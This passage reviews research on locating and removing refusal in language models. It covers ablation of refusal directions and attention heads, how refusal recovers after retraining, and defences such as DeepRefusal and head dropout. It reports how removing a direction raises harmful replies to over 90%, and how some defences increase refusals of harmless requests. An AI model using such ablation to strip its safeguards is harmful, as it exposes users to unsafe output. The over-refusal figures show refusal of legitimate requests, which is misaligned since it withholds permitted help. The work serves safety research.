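Recovery can also make a region that contributes to a behavior seem uninvolved. Bell and Bultitude describe two areas in monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. A researcher who lesioned only the frontal eye field and tested the monkeys after they recovered might wrongly conclude that it played no role in eye movements.

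Ablating part of a language model is like injecting muscimol that never wears off. Later layers lose an input, and their weights do not adjust to its absence. An ablation study can therefore overstate how much refusal depends on the ablated part, for the same reason that the injections overstated the role of the brain region they silenced.

### Relearning a removed concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied recovery in three small language models trained to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses names or marks the wrong words:

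| Stage | DistilBERT, top neurons removed | DistilGPT2, top neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After the lesion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 passes through the training data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability, then regained nearly all of it in two passes of retraining. The model had originally learned the task in only three passes, so the retraining may have taught much of it again from scratch.

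In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did far more harm than removing the top-ranked ones, so the ranking had not found the neurons that the task most depended on. Lo and colleagues treat this result as expected, because random neurons do not capture coherent concepts, but removing the most important neurons should have done more harm than removing a random half.

The concept also seemed to move to an earlier layer. Before the lesion, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names (22%). After retraining, its share was 9%, and a layer two steps earlier had the largest (20%). One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well. Neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to something similar before.

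This evidence of relocation comes from activations, so it does not show that the task now depends on the new neurons. Testing that would require ablating those neurons too.

### Few examples are enough to restore refusal

Refusal can return after very little training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples cut the rate of harmful replies to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless samples, and 50 did so in models fine-tuned on 5,000. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored safety in five fine-tuned models with a few passes over a single example.

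Nobody had ablated any part of the model in either case. Fine-tuning may leave the mechanism for refusal in place but stop the model from using it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that starting the reply with "I'm sorry" substantially reduced harmful replies without any training, which supports this reading. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must still have had some of that information itself.

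But fast relearning does not prove that refusal survived. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that activations in three base models without safety training distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost as well as those in the chat models built on them. The base models scored 91% to 94% and the chat models 95% to 98%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A base model might therefore also learn to refuse from a handful of examples, because it only has to connect a distinction it already makes to refusing.

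The closest thing to retraining after a refusal lesion is a method for making models safer. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, find a direction whose removal stops refusal, then train the model to refuse while that direction is missing. They find another direction in the retrained model, remove both, train again, and repeat. With the directions found so far spanned by the perpendicular, length-1 columns of a matrix Q, the lesion is

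x′ = x − QQᵀx

If the first two directions are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, ablating them changes an activation of (3, 4, 2) to (0, 0, 2). The model can then refuse only by using the third axis.

Models trained this way learned several refusal directions that worked independently, so refusal can be relearned along a new direction when the old ones are blocked. But Coalson and Hong were trying to make a model robust, not to measure recovery, and each round of training used a fixed set of 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals. A model could probably learn to refuse from that many examples even if no refusal mechanism had survived the lesion.

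### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have ablated refusal, retrained the model in small steps, and measured how fast refusal returned, where in the model it returned, and how much data this took. Such a study would have to keep the lesion in place throughout retraining, since the damaged part might otherwise relearn its original function.

The retraining experiment would also need a control model that had never had refusal training. A good control would have the same lesion and the same instruction training as the chat model, but with every refusal removed from the training data. A base model would be a poor control because it has not learned to hold a conversation. Suppose the lesioned chat model refuses 90% of harmful requests after training on 10 examples of refusal. If the control needs 500 examples to reach the same rate, much of what the chat model had learned about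 refusing must have survived the lesion. If the control needs only 12, the examples probably taught both models to refuse from scratch, and the quick return would reveal little about the lesion.

Another copy of the lesioned chat model should be trained only on harmless conversations. Its later layers could then adjust to the missing input without any training on refusals, much as HVC adjusted to the loss of Nif. If refusal returned, the lesioned part was probably permissive. The result would be harder to interpret if refusal did not return, because training on harmless data can weaken refusal even without a lesion.

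*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) recalculates the refusal direction after each stage of training and records its length, its angle to the original direction, and how much removing it reduces refusal. The recovery study could use this method, but it would also have to identify the components that write the new direction, because the direction could change while the same attention heads still write it.

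A final lesion to the components that had become important would test whether the recovered refusal depended on them. The same lesion in the original chat model would show whether refusal already depended on them there.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Other researchers have made the lesion part of safety training. Yu and colleagues introduced ReFAT in 2024. According to Coalson and Hong, it trains a model to keep refusing while a refusal direction is ablated. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random places during training.

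DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability p, then selects each token within that layer with probability p. At p = 0.5, it removes the direction from about a quarter of the activations in any one pass. The model has to refuse harmful requests anyway, including some where the reply has already begun to comply. Xie and colleagues then compared Llama-3 8B after several kinds of extra training:

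| Extra training | Harmful replies, intact | Harmful replies, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 92.5% |
| Examples of refusal | 0.2% | 83.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Latent adversarial training disturbs the residual stream during training so that the model learns to resist harmful outputs despite the disturbance. It made almost no difference to the effect of this lesion, so training under disturbance in general was not enough to protect against it. It also lowered the model's score on GSM8K arithmetic problems from 75% to 60%.

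Training with refusal directions did not always protect models against their removal. When Xie and colleagues trained with a separate direction for each layer, removing a single direction still led to harmful replies 77.4% of the time. When they recalculated the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do in ReFAT, the rate was 75.8%. The second experiment covered only one part of ReFAT, used within another method.

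The percentages in the last column come from removing a direction recalculated for each retrained model. Xie and colleagues also tested removing the original model's direction. In Llama-2 7B after DeepRefusal training, removing the original direction produced no harmful replies, while removing the recalculated one made 36.9% of replies harmful. Refusal in that model had at least partly moved to a different direction. A researcher who tested only the original direction would have concluded that no single direction mattered any more.

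Protection against the lesion had a cost. Xie and colleagues varied p and measured how often Llama-3 refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

| Probability p | Harmful replies, direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

(At p = 0.5, the harmful-reply rate of 3.3% differs slightly from the 0.2% in the main comparison.)

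The effect of the lesion nearly disappears between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.3, the direction is missing from only about 9% of activations, so the model may still be able to rely on what remains of it. False refusals rise most steeply above 0.5, where more ablation adds almost no protection. Perhaps the original direction helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, and a model that can rarely use it in training learns to refuse more broadly.

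Coalson and Hong's models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average. That figure can't be compared with Xie and colleagues' rates because the two teams used different models and mixtures of prompts.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, lesioned attention heads instead of directions. They trained a model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions, silencing each head with probability 0.5 and doubling the output of the rest to keep the average total the same. They silenced no heads while training it on harmless instructions.

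An invented example shows why training with heads silenced at random should spread refusal across more heads. Suppose a model refuses when its heads supply at least 5 points in total. In model A, one head supplies 10 points, while in model B, ten heads supply 1 point each. Both models refuse when intact. With half the heads silenced at random, model A refuses only half the time. Model B refuses if at least three of its ten heads remain, since each remaining head now supplies 2 points, and this happens about 95% of the time. Training under these conditions therefore rewards arrangements like model B's.

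A later study that removed one head at a time would find a crucial head in A and none in B, although the intact models behave alike.

To test real models, Huang and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly they wrote along the refusal direction and removed up to 200 of them, starting from the top. Before the special training, removing a moderate number of heads sharply increased harmful replies in models such as Llama-3 8B. Afterwards, the rate rose much more gradually. The rate of false refusals on a set of difficult harmless requests hardly changed:

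| Model | Before head dropout | After head dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 14.5% | 13.3% |

The comparison has no matched control, because the baseline is the original model. The trained models received extra refusal training as well as head dropout, and the extra training alone might have made refusal harder to remove. A matched control would receive the same extra training without head dropout.

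The harmful-reply rate is also hard to interpret after large lesions. When Huang and colleagues removed 100 heads from Qwen, 4% of its replies began "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", which suggests confusion rather than refusal. With 200 heads removed, the share rose to 46%.

### A location that depends on training

Safety data in pretraining may also affect how much refusal survives ablation. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after removing a direction. A version trained on unsafe text rewritten as educational material lost many of its refusals, while one also trained on refusal dialogues and on labels marking harmful text lost very few.

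The study may have missed the refusal direction in the second version. According to its description of the method, the team subtracted each group's average from the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. Suppose two harmful prompts have values of 8 and 10 on some axis and two harmless ones have 1 and 3. Subtracting the group averages, 9 and 2, leaves −1 and 1 in both groups, which removes the difference between harmful and harmless. A direction chosen this way may have little to do with refusal. The lesion did reduce refusals in several models, but a model that kept refusing may have used a direction the method did not find.

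The evidence from DeepRefusal is stronger because it compares the same model before and after retraining, with the direction recalculated each time. Refusal in Llama-3 depended almost completely on this direction before retraining. After one pass of fine-tuning, which took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor, the model could refuse without it. A claim that refusal is located in a particular direction or set of heads therefore applies to one version of a model, and may stop being true after further training even if the model's replies to ordinary requests do not change.

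For the same reason, results may not carry over between different companies' models, or between generations of one company's models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had refusal training, while GPT-5 Thinking had safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the reply is safe rather than on whether to refuse the request. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the paper also describes a pair of experimental models that differ only in the type of safety training. Making the same lesions in both would directly test whether safety training determines where refusal is located.
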